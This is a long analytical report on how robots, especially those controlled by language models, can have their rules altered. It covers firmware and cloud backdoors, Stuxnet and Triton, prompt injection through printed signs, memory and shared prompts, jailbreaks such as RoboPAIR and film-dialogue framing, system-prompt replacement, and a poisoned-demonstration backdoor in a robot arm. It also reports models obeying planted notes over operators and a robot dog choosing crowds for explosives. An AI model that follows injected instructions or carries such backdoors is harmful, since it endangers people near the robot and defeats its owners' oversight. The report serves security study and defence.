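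Unitree encrypts its updates, but NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that an attacker can obtain the key material, alter an update and make the robot accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree sold as of 26 February 2026. The entry adds that there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered update without the owner's knowledge. An intruder would still need to get it onto the robot, perhaps by deceiving the owner or through a dishonest repairer.

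Maintenance staff need deep access to a machine's software, and manufacturers sometimes leave the tools that provide it switched on in the finished product. The third robot that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, an autonomous lawnmower called the Hookii Neomow, had a debugging service that gave anyone on the local network full control without a password. On the mower, they found login details for the manufacturer's message server that were the same on every machine in the fleet. The server also still had its default administrator password. Through the server, they could see 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

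The mower also stored the boundaries of its owner's property and its mowing zones, which are rules in the same sense as the no-go areas in Nav2. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not report moving a boundary, but someone with full control of the mower could presumably have done so.

A supplier's own remote access can bypass the owner's precautions. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that Unitree had sold its Go1 robot dog with a preinstalled remote-access service. Anyone who found the service's public interface could see where the robots were and watch their camera feeds. If the owner had not changed the default password, an attacker could also take full control of the robot. Makris, who also found this flaw with Finisterre, could not say whether it was deliberate or the result of careless engineering.

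Unitree shut the service down and said hackers had illegally obtained the management key of a third-party cloud service and used it to modify data and programs on users' machines. If this is accurate, outsiders changed the software on customers' robots through a company the customers had probably never heard of. In another case, Qu, Xu and Xiao claim in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk listed by the Chaos Computer Club, that a flaw in cloud management let them take over any internet-connected G1.

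### Which routes reach the rules

Some intrusions into a robot's control software leave its rules unchanged. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, model a ground robot that receives its commands from a nearby server, which gets plans from a language model in the cloud. The server stores the system prompt, the safety policy, a library of skills with limits on their use, and a memory of the current task. Nagaraja and colleagues identify six points where untrusted material enters the system, and these differ considerably in what they let an intruder change.

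| Entry point | What an intruder can change there | Possible way to the stored rules |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's interface | Task instructions | A stolen login combined with a flaw that grants higher privileges |
| Link to the cloud model | The prompt on its way out, the plan on its way back | A crafted reply that runs as code on the server |
| External camera | Images, including any words in them | A crafted image that exploits a flaw in the decoding software |
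| Outside information services | Maps, weather reports, site notices | Injected instructions that the server saves |
| Wireless link to the robot | Commands, status reports and sensor readings | No direct one |
| Physical surroundings | Whatever the sensors detect | Written instructions in view that the server saves |

Prompt injection can override the stored rules without gaining access to them. For every plan, the server assembles a new prompt from the safety policy, the task and a description of the scene. The model may disregard the policy and follow a notice, planted in an outside database, saying that obstacle avoidance no longer applies in the area. Replacing a command on the wireless link bypasses the rules altogether, whereas a false GPS signal changes only the input data.

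Some attacks move from one category to another. If the server saves an injected instruction in its memory or policy files, the instruction returns in later prompts, so a single intrusion becomes a lasting rule change. Nagaraja and colleagues also note that no part of the system keeps tamper-proof records, so after an accident an investigator could not tell a bad order from a bad plan or a false sensor reading.

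This analysis has not been tested on a robot. It assumes that intruders start without privileged access and that nobody tampered with the language model before delivery, so it leaves out most of what insiders and suppliers can do.

Better message protection doesn't stop attacks that feed a robot false data. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) explains that the security features of ROS 2 protect a message once it has entered the network. They cannot establish whether its contents match the robot's real surroundings, so an authenticated camera can still send an encrypted picture of a fake obstacle.

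In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) argues that an adversary can alter a robot's task through its environment, without changing its hardware or software. In one example, a robot is carrying medicine home from a pharmacy. Thieves block its way with cardboard boxes, wait for it to choose a new path, and move the boxes again until it enters an alley where they can steal it. The robot's rule for avoiding obstacles works as intended, and the thieves use it to steer the robot. In another example, an arsonist replaces a building's fire extinguishers with printed pictures before setting a fire, so that a patrolling robot reports nothing wrong. Colledanchise tested such a picture on a commercial image-recognition service, which labelled it a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence.

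Most of his cases are thought experiments. The attacks require no knowledge of computer security, but they need someone on the spot, unlike a stolen password that works on a whole fleet. One of them does change a rule. A nurse teaches a new care robot to lift patients by showing it a movement that hurts them, and the robot learns it as the correct one. This is rule substitution by an authorised user through the normal teaching procedure, so there is no break-in to detect.

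### Stuxnet

The closest real precedents for replacing a robot's rules come from industrial plants, where small computers called programmable controllers open valves and set motor speeds by following logic that engineers load into them. These controllers are much simpler than autonomous robots, but their logic is a set of rules in the same sense.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that a Belarusian security company discovered in 2010, replaced control logic at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The New York Times attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged a role. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm had to arrive on USB drives or contractors' computers. It infected the machines that engineers used to program Siemens controllers. When it detected its target equipment, it wrote its own code into the controllers,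 which could not check who had written it.

Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes two versions of the attack, both aimed at centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The earlier version closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack so the operators saw nothing wrong. The later version changed the speed of the rotors. It raised them from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes. During these speed changes, the plant's legitimate control code stopped running, and the operators' displays kept showing the normal speed.

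Such changes of speed put great strain on a rotor. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The evidence is circumstantial, since inspectors could see that the plant had removed machines but couldn't see why, and this type of centrifuge often broke down anyway.

Langner thinks the attackers could have caused far more damage at once but chose not to, because occasional breakages would look like poor workmanship. If he is right, Stuxnet replaced the machines' rules in a way that made the damage look like random faults. Unlike the erratic robot in the shell game, the rotors at Natanz were out of sight, and the staff were used to failures.

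Stuxnet also hid its changes to a controller's program by showing the original code to any engineer who read the program through an infected computer. So comparing a machine's rules with an approved copy is only useful if the intruder doesn't control the computer that makes the comparison.

### Triton

In 2017, intruders targeted the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the computers that ran production. They monitored the plant for dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure, and shut the process down if the normal controls failed to correct the problem.

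The security company FireEye described the attack that December and named the malware Triton. The intruders had gained remote access to an engineering workstation that could program the safety controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model. Each controller had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but the staff had left the switches in the position that allowed it. Triton placed code in the controllers' memory that would have let the intruders alter the safety logic later.

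A Triconex controller runs its program on three processors and compares them. The intruders' altered code failed one of these checks, so the controllers treated it as an internal fault and went into their safe state, which shut down the process. FireEye judged that the intruders had stopped the plant by accident while working on a way to cause physical damage. The US Department of Justice gave a similar account in 2022, when it published charges against an employee of a Russian research institute. It said the malware was supposed to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, but instead caused two automatic emergency shutdowns.

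An intruder who wants to replace rules unnoticed has to write new ones that run correctly on the target machine, pass its internal checks and leave everything else working. A mistake in any of these makes the attempt look like random rule injection. The makers of Stuxnet apparently took care to avoid such mistakes. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges like those at Natanz.

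Engineers mistook the first shutdown, in June, for an equipment fault, and the intruders stayed in the network until a second shutdown in August led to a proper investigation. The plant was also lucky that a chemical process, unlike a drone in flight, is usually safest when it stops. The designers had built the controllers to stop the process if they failed.

### AI models that help intruders

Stuxnet and Triton needed expert teams, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that generative AI has made much of that expertise unnecessary for attacking consumer robots. Their tool, which lets a language model run security tests, began with only the product names of the lawnmower, the exoskeleton and the window cleaner. Human operators guided the tests and stepped in for safety when the tests reached the manufacturers' cloud systems. The team found 38 flaws and rated 30 of them high or critical.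 They claim that such work previously took months of specialised research.

Their own comparison supports a smaller time saving. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results. The reported speed-up across the three robots is three to five times. The times are approximate and did not come from a controlled measurement. The team had not confirmed two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws with a working attack. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which builds the tool.

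The three robots were also easy targets. IOActive, whose researcher Lucas Apa worked on both the 2017 survey and the AI study, notes that none of them had the basic protections he had recommended nine years earlier. The G1 had more defences, including encryption and randomised memory addresses, and Laflamme spent about three months on it. Laflamme co-wrote the AI study, so he almost certainly knew about such tools.

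The drop in required skill may matter more than the hours saved. Even a five-hour job requires finding and paying an expert, but if a language model supplies most of the expertise, the same flaws come within reach of a disgruntled customer or a petty criminal. Manufacturers don't seem to be speeding up repairs to match. In 2017, four of the six manufacturers answered Cerrudo and Apa's reports, and one flaw was patched more than a year later. In 2026, the exoskeleton's maker replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports or outside security research.

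The study measured how quickly an AI-assisted team could find flaws and break in. It did not test whether the model could write replacement rules that a robot would run without visible trouble, which is the step where Triton failed. If breaking in becomes easy before writing such rules does, the most likely result is more intrusions that end in a malfunction. If the robot has no safe way to stop, a malfunction may be enough to cause the harm an attacker wants.

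## Rewriting the instructions of robots run by language models

The intruders at the Saudi plant failed because their replacement logic had to run correctly on one particular kind of controller. An intruder doesn't need to write such code for a robot run by a language model, because the robot's standing rules are ordinary sentences. Anyone who can write instructions for a new employee can write rules for such a robot, and the model will work out the details.

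### Rules in ordinary language

The system prompt of a reception robot might include instructions to speak English, greet visitors with a wave and never discuss one visitor with another. The model generates its next words or action based on this text, what people say and what the camera shows. Unless the designers add a rule checker, the rule against discussing visitors depends entirely on the model's tendency to follow it.

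Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over later text, and to refuse some requests no matter who makes them. An intruder who talks to the robot therefore has to get the model to disregard its instructions. Replacing the system prompt avoids this obstacle, because the model treats the new text as the owner's instructions. But replacing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any refusals that come from its training should remain.

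Random rule injection would probably have less dramatic effects on these robots than on a drone's autopilot. A model given a page of nonsense as its system prompt would presumably fall back on its training and behave like a general-purpose chatbot, without the owner's restrictions.

### The Reachy Mini experiment

In July 2026, researchers at the University of Derby tried both approaches on a Reachy Mini Lite, a social robot from Pollen Robotics with a camera, microphones, a speaker and a motorised head. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* describes how a nearby computer runs the robot's software and passes conversations to a language model in the cloud. The owner can change the robot's behaviour through a web page that stores "personalities", each of which is mainly a text file containing a system prompt.

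The researchers first tried to manipulate the model with eleven prompts they wrote by hand, which included false claims of identity, requests to reveal the system prompt and attempts to get past safety limits. They counted none of these as a success. They then changed the stored personality, once from the robot's own computer and once from another device on the same network. Both attempts worked in under two seconds and without a password. The robot answered in French after the first and in Spanish after the second. The new personality survived a restart, although the researchers claim this only for the attack from the robot's own computer in the paper's introduction.

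The eleven failed prompts and the two successful attempts at replacing the system prompt are hard to compare. The prompts asked for things the model had reason to refuse, whereas the replaced system prompt asked for a change of language, which the model might have granted to anyone. The experiment shows that a stranger on the network could write this robot's standing instructions, but not whether the model would have obeyed harmful ones. The Derby team also warn that an intruder could spy through the camera or manipulate care-home residents who trust the robot, but they did not test either. They tested one product, and they acknowledge that an automated attack would try far more than eleven prompts.

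They rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or "medium", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for software flaws. The score would have been higher if an attacker could have carried out the whole attack from outside the local network, or if the test had exposed private data or stopped the robot from working. Most company and guest networks prevent wireless devices from contacting each other, which would block the attack, but the home router in the test did not. A malicious web page could carry out part of the attack from outside the network. If someone on the robot's network opened the page, it could store a new personality on the robot but not activate it.

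To find out whether Pollen Robotics had made an unusual mistake, the researchers examined 59 public code repositories that seemed to combine similar web tools with robots and language models. Twelve were genuine applications, but one of those went offline before the team could read its code. Ten of the other 11 let anyone who could reach them change the machine's state without logging in. One of the ten was a receptionist robot with an unprotected shutdown function. The eleventh was open because of its framework's default settings. An open interface lets developers conveniently adjust a robot from a second computer, but it becomes dangerous when the same settings reach a customer's home. The repositories held hobby and student projects, so the survey does not show how many robots on sale have this flaw.

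### Talking a robot out of its rules

A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does something its developers trained it to refuse. Huang and colleagues explain that jailbreaking a robot is harder than jailbreaking a chatbot because the model must also produce commands that the robot can run. Older methods often failed because the model invented functions that the robot did not have. In 2024, an automated method called RoboPAIR overcame this by using one language model to rewrite the requests and another to check whether the robot could carry them out. Choi reported in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that RoboPAIR had a 100% success rate on a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a driving simulator.

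Those systems ran models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that the robots his team tested easily rejected openly malicious commands but complied when the team presented a request as film dialogue. One robot dog picked out crowds as places to plant an explosive. The article is an opinion piece that does not name the models or give success rates, so it shows that the weakness persisted but not how common it is.

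A robot's spoken refusal is poor evidence that it won't carry out the command. Huang and colleagues describe BadRobot, a voice-command attack that exploited cases where the model refused in words but still generated the harmful action. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that a later benchmark, Shawshank, achieved 2.5 times BadRobot's success rate by planting cues in the robot's surroundings instead of giving it malicious orders.

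### Signs, speech and false readings

According to *AuthGuard-R* (2026), prompt injection can reach a robot through transcribed speech, its memory and messages from other agents, as well as through signs and web pages.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) measured how often vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, follow printed notes. The researchers photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a note, and asked three models where a robot arm should put a fruit. They varied the note, the layout and the operator's command across 5,670 trials. The percentages below are the share of trials in which the model's plan followed the note. Ranges show how the results varied between commands.

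| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule, operator had stated none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule, operator had stated one | 20% | 38% | 6% |
| Notice that claimed official authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradiction of the operator's command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| All notes together | 27% | 29% | 5% |

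A note that rewrote the sorting rule worked only if the operator had stated a rule for it to replace. Clear instructions therefore made this tampering possible, though they would normally seem safer.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the models' written reasoning mentioned the note, so misreading the scene does not explain why they followed it. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low figure to inattention to text in the picture, which a more noticeable sign might overcome. That can only be part of the explanation, because by their count Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about a fifth of the failed attacks. The trials ended with a written plan and did not involve moving a robot arm.

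In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed signs could mislead a model controlling a real robotic vehicle. They parked another vehicle in its path, so the model should have ordered a stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in about 4% of cases. It did so in 88% of cases with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with one beside the route. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with it beside the route. In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned the danger of a collision but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go.

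In simulated landings, a drone that had always chosen a clear roof flew to one littered with debris in 92% of runs after the researchers added a sign there saying it was safe. The sign made a false statement about the roof rather than giving an order, so it was closer to sensor deception than to a new rule. Ordinary labels may have failed in the sorting task because the operator had already given the sorting robot a destination or a rule, whereas the drone had to judge which roof was safe.

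Burbano and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knew the target model's system prompt and used a program to tune the signs' wording and appearance against that model. Samarakoon and colleagues used plain, untuned notes, so their lower success rates may be closer to what a casual intruder would achieve.

The simplest defence is to hide all text from the model, which stopped every attack in the sorting task. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene was less reliable, cutting the attacks' success rate to 0.3% for Gemini but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o. Either defence could make a robot useless for fetching the right medicine. Burbano and colleagues add that a driverless car has to understand a road worker's sign but cannot authenticate everyone on a public street who might need to direct it.

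A larger model isn't necessarily safer. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) ran a simulated wheeled robot that was supposed to go to one zone, and gave it text meant to send it to another, a harmless but unauthorised diversion. A Llama model with 70 billion weights obeyed all three versions of the text every time, as did a Gemma model with about 4 billion. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights resisted a plain override every time but always obeyed the other two versions. Each version ran 100 times on each model, but at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical from run to run, so the 300 runs per model give little more evidence than one run of each version would. A filter blocked all the known versions, but two of 19 disguised ones got through in nearly every trial. Dorzhiev also found that spoken instructions kept their meaning through automatic transcription, despite errors in the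 text.

In another test, Dorzhiev sent false range readings to the robot's software, which converted them into a written list of obstacles and inserted it into the system prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned or stopped as the attacker intended in every run. But the list contained no instructions, so this was sensor deception that happened to pass through the system prompt, and a robot should stop when its readings show obstacles on every side. An intruder with that much access could have sent commands straight to the motors, but false readings are stealthier because they leave a log in which every movement looks justified.

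Most of the models in these tests were older or smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for a robot that uses a leading model.

### Instructions that stay in memory

A sign normally affects a robot only while the sign is in view, but an instruction that the robot saves in its memory appears again in later prompts.

The Reachy Mini has such a memory. In one of the eleven failed prompts, the speaker asked the robot to remember them as an administrator, and the model saved the false claim. The Derby team counted the prompt as a failure because the robot did nothing unauthorised in that session, but the entry remained available to later sessions. The memory tool's rule against saving sensitive data existed only as text given to the model. When the researchers bypassed the model and called the storage function directly, it accepted all four kinds of forbidden data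 they tried, including a Wi-Fi password and a medical diagnosis.

Most measurements of memory attacks come from software agents without bodies. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that such attacks succeeded in about 50% of cases on average across two agents. Agents that read and wrote memory more freely were more vulnerable, and defences against ordinary prompt injection gave only partial protection. *MemoryDojo* (2026) cites tests in which filters on what enters the memory admitted records that became harmful only in combination, as some drone settings do.

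Published success rates for attacks on memory need careful reading because these attacks have two stages: storing a false entry and having it take effect later. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a rate measured after the entry is stored does not describe the whole attack. If, for example, half of all attempts stored a false entry and 80% of those entries later took effect, the attack would work 40% of the time.

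*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a lasting false memory could make a robot repeat an unsafe action. The warning is plausible, but there is little evidence from machines that move. The survey's closest example is AgentPoison, which plants a backdoor in an agent's memory. Its developers tested it on a driving agent and on healthcare software.

### From one robot to its teammates

When several robots share a language model, an instruction aimed at one can change what another does. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested this in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), using 252 runs in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o-mini chose the actions of up to three robots, whose tasks were to put food or tableware in the fridge or to slice food. The injected text told the robots to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in the microwave. Most attack conditions had only five runs. The researchers inserted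 the text directly into the robots' task or observations, where a camera could not misread it, so they describe their attack success rates as an upper limit.

The first tests used a single robot. In 54 of 80 runs it carried out at least part of the attack, and in ten of those it also finished its own task. In 20 runs it did neither. False reports that the fridge was broken, for instance, usually left the robot stuck without making it do anything destructive. Leaving a robot stuck can itself be an attack, and *AuthGuard-R* notes that plausible false warnings can keep a robot stopped.

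The success of longer attacks depended on where the text entered the system. Text in the task instructions reached the component that divides a job into steps, which could then organise the four-step knife sequence, but text in the observations reached only the component that picks the next action. When the text was in the observations, the robot completed on average 15% of the knife sequence and 63% of the simpler instruction to break two objects.

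In the two-robot runs, both robots' observations went to the model in one shared prompt. When the researchers injected text into the first robot's observations, the second robot took harmful actions in all five runs, although its own observations were clean. In a repeat, it did so in three of five runs. When they targeted the second robot, the first never joined in. With three robots, text aimed at the first affected each of the others in 60% of runs, while text aimed at the last affected neither of the other two.

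Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this one-way spread to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it reaches text aimed at the second. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the system, in which one request contains every robot's observations, so the model has all the text before it writes any action. The model may instead tend to give unexpected jobs to the second robot. When both robots received the injected text, the second performed an average of 7.2 harmful actions and the first 2.4, which fits this explanation. But the robots kept the same places in the prompt throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of position from other differences between them.

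This delegation makes the attack hard to trace. When the text targeted the first robot, that robot mostly kept working on the groceries and performed 0.6 harmful actions per run, while its teammate performed 2.0. The team finished its assigned task in three of the five runs. An owner who checked only that the food was in the fridge would not notice the attack, and one who found the broken mug would probably suspect the wrong robot.

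Nagaraja and colleagues then gave each robot a separate request to the model. The attack had spread to the second robot in three of five runs with a shared prompt, but it spread in none of five runs with separate requests. If separation had no effect, chance alone would put all three affected runs in the shared-prompt group about one time in twelve, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. A test with three robots also produced no spread, which strengthens the evidence that separation helps. The targeted robot still followed the text in its own observations.

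The robots still shared a memory, which the researchers used to get around the separation. They tried eleven new versions of the instruction once each, and none made the second robot do anything harmful. A twelfth presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food the robot was moving. This story entered the shared memory in all five further runs. In four of them, it also appeared in the second robot's written reasoning, though the robot's actions usually remained correct. In one run, the robot broke the egg after finishing its assigned task.

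Robots that each had their own model and memory would avoid both routes. But they would still have to exchange messages to work together, and those messages could carry an injected instruction.

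## Corrupting the models that generate rules and actions

Signs, injected text and replaced system prompts change what a robot's model reads. An intruder can also corrupt the model itself, or the rules it writes for another component to enforce. On some robots, a language model generates the constraints on the robot's actions, so a fault in the model carries over to them. On others, a vision-language-action model controls the movements without any written rules.

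### How RoboGuard writes its constraints

RoboGuard, the system from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, combines a rule generator with a rule checker. Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives the generating model a list of the robot's commands and a few general rules. Most of the tests used three: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas. While the robot works, its mapping software keeps sending the model a list of places, objects and the routes between them. The model goes through the rules one at a time and writes constraints in temporal logic that refer to the robot's commands and to entries on its map, as in goto(ward_2).

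RoboGuard joins the constraints with "and" (∧) into a single formula,

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

and converts it into a finite-state machine. The robot carries out the planner's proposed commands only if this machine accepts them.

Take a hospital robot with the rule "do not block exits" and a map that lists corridor_1, ward_2 and exit_3. (This example is an illustration, not one of the tests.) RoboGuard's instructions to the generating model suggest a pattern for rules about blocking, which here gives

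□(goto(exit_3) → ◇¬goto(exit_3))

where → means "implies" and ◇ means "eventually", while □ and ¬ again mean "always" and "not". The robot may drive to the exit as long as some other command follows. The plan "goto(corridor_1), goto(exit_3)" fails because it ends at the exit, and adding "goto(ward_2)" makes it pass. The formula constrains commands rather than positions, so a robot that broke down in the doorway on its way back to the ward would still satisfy it.

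Now suppose the mapping software fails to recognise the exit and lists the same spot as ground_7. The model has instructions not to infer much from generic names. The rule matches nothing on the map, so the model generates no constraint from it. Any plan that ends at ground_7 passes the checker, and the robot parks in front of the fire door even though the policy, the model and the checker are all intact.

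A missing map entry does no harm if the mapping software adds it in time. In a physical test, researchers told a robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated a constraint that kept the robot away from them. An attacker who could keep an object off the map would stop RoboGuard from generating constraints about it.

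### Results against attackers who can see the rules

RoboGuard's designers prove that the checker will never pass a plan that violates φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not establish that φ_safe itself is correct. That depends on the model that generates it, which the designers isolate from the user. This model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak that compromises the planner has no direct way to reach it. An attacker could still influence the model through the scene description, and the designers acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures.

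They tested the system with 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environments, for 210 trials per attack. In the last four rows of the table, RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak method, attacked the guarded robot directly, with access to progressively more of the robot's internal state.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
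| Request presented as a film role | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, sees RoboGuard's verdicts | not tested | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also sees the map | not tested | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, sees verdicts and constraints | not tested | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, sees all of these | not tested | 5.2% |

The designers' summary figure of under 3% therefore doesn't hold for the best-informed attackers. Harmless tasks succeeded every time with or without RoboGuard. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. With only 35 trials, though, the true success rate with RoboGuard on could be as high as 8%.

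Only the two best-informed attackers could read the constraints, and none could change them. The 5.2% measures how well RoboGuard withstands clever wording, and an intruder who altered the generating model would have a different and probably easier task. One of the designers' experiments hints at this. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote its constraints, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. It reached 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random, though the added randomness made no difference with the reasoning left in place. The model had no harmful aim, but it wrote constraints badly enough to let through about six times as many attacks.

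### When the constraint itself is wrong

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, compared RoboGuard with their own system, RuleGraph. Four of 70 attacks (5.7%) got past RoboGuard, and seven (10%) did when the attacker could see its constraints. Both rates are higher than those RoboGuard's designers reported, but with so few successes the difference could be due to chance. The more useful finding is that every harmful plan that passed did so because RoboGuard's model had generated a wrong constraint.

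In one case, an instruction included leaving an oven on with its door open. The model generated the rule □¬switchoff(oven), which forbids the robot to turn the oven off. The checker passed the dangerous plan and would have blocked any plan to turn the oven off. The error resembles the reversed sign in the shell game, except that nobody planted it. An intruder who controlled the generating model could write the same rule on purpose, and RoboGuard's proof would then guarantee that the robot's plans obeyed it.

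Another case is harder to interpret. An attacker instructed the robot to take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet and put it on a closet shelf. The model's rules forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, and they included a constraint that the detector must end up on the shelf. The model isn't supposed to receive the user's request, so it should have had no information about where the attacker wanted the detector. Perhaps something in the scene description suggested the shelf, or the re-test did not fully isolate the model. If the model was not fully isolated, that study understates RoboGuard's performance.

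RuleGraph divides the work among five software agents, which write the rules, split up the instruction, set a safe goal, plan towards it and check the result. No attack succeeded against it, either in the 70 trials or on 97 longer instructions that mostly mixed harmless and harmful steps. RoboGuard let nine of those 97 attacks through. In the main tests, all five of RuleGraph's agents ran on the same language model, GPT-4o. Several checks by one model can catch its occasional mistakes, but a backdoor in that model would be present in all five agents.

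### Constitutions written from data

Engineers wrote RoboGuard's general rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had models write the general rules as well. They call a set of such rules a constitution, and it consists of ordinary sentences placed at the start of a model's prompt.

The team began with everyday pictures of homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras. For each picture, a model described a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then listed good and bad actions for the new scene and wrote rules against the bad ones. To build a constitution, software left out any rules that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. For some constitutions, a model also generated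 situations in which a rule gave the wrong answer and amended the rule to cover them.

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, their collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation, and measured the share of answers that matched human judgements. With the best constitution, the model scored 84.3%, averaged over two tests. In the normal test, it scored 87.7% with the constitution and 83.6% without one. In the other, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying any constitution it had. It then scored 80.9% with the constitution and 33.6% without one.

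So a good constitution can restrain a model with bad values, at least when those values come from a line in its prompt. Specific rules help most, because a model with a reversed sense of right and wrong can still tell whether a robot has left a fenced area.

These experiments corrupted the model's values but not the pictures, the merging step or the finished constitution, so they don't show how well the method would resist an attack on the rules themselves. The nearest thing to such a test is a one-line baseline constitution called "No Rules". Sermanet and colleagues gave a checking model seven driving commands that would cause a crash or another serious violation, and asked whether each violated the model's constitution. The model caught all seven with several of the generated constitutions, but only one with "No Rules".

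The same model also caught all seven when it had no constitution and was asked whether the command was undesirable. It could apparently recognise the danger all along, but an empty set of rules gave it no grounds to object. A checker that asks only whether an action breaks the rules will therefore enforce whatever an intruder has written into them. Also asking whether the action is undesirable would take little extra effort, though seven cases are very few to base a design on.

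Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it. That would take a lot of work for the best one, which has 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. A harmful exception in the middle of an amended rule would be easy to miss. Another of their constitutions has 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, which a person can read in a quarter of an hour. It scored 82.3%, two percentage points below the best one, which seems an acceptable loss for rules that are so much easier to review.

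### Two bad demonstrations among two hundred

A vision-language-action model learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly, often with a person steering it. Training typically adjusts the model's weights to minimise

L = −average of log p(a | I, T, s)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated movement a, given the camera image I, the instruction T and the positions of the robot's joints s. Nothing in this formula tests whether a demonstration was a good one. If a few recordings show a wrong movement, and the same unusual feature appears in all of them, the model can reduce L by learning two habits: the right movement for ordinary scenes and the wrong one for scenes with that feature. The feature is then the trigger of a backdoor.

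Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, planted such a backdoor in a model that controlled a real robot arm. They trained it on four tabletop tasks, with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each. If a particular extra object was on the table, the arm was supposed to ignore its instruction and move that object to a place the attacker chose. They tested each task 20 times with this trigger object and 20 times without it.

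| Instructed task | Done, no trigger | Attacker's movement completed, trigger present | Instructed task failed, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| Apple into bowl | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| Cup into tray | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| Longer task with apple, bowl and tray | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| All four (80 trials) | 48 | 46 | 72 |

The 72 failures overstate the effect of the trigger, because the arm also failed 32 of 80 trials without it. A fairer measure is the drop in successes, from 48 without the trigger to eight with it.

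The 46 completed hijacks are more impressive than they look, because the arm did the attacker's tasks about as reliably as its owner's, which it completed 48 times in 80. On the longest task, it did what the attacker wanted more than twice as often as what its owner wanted, presumably because moving one object is easier than a job with several stages. In the other 26 disrupted trials, the arm completed neither task, which an onlooker would probably take for an ordinary malfunction.

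Testing the arm without the trigger would not have exposed the backdoor. A model trained only on clean demonstrations succeeded in 50 of 80 trials, and the backdoored model's result without the trigger differed by only two successes, which chance could easily explain in a sample of that size.

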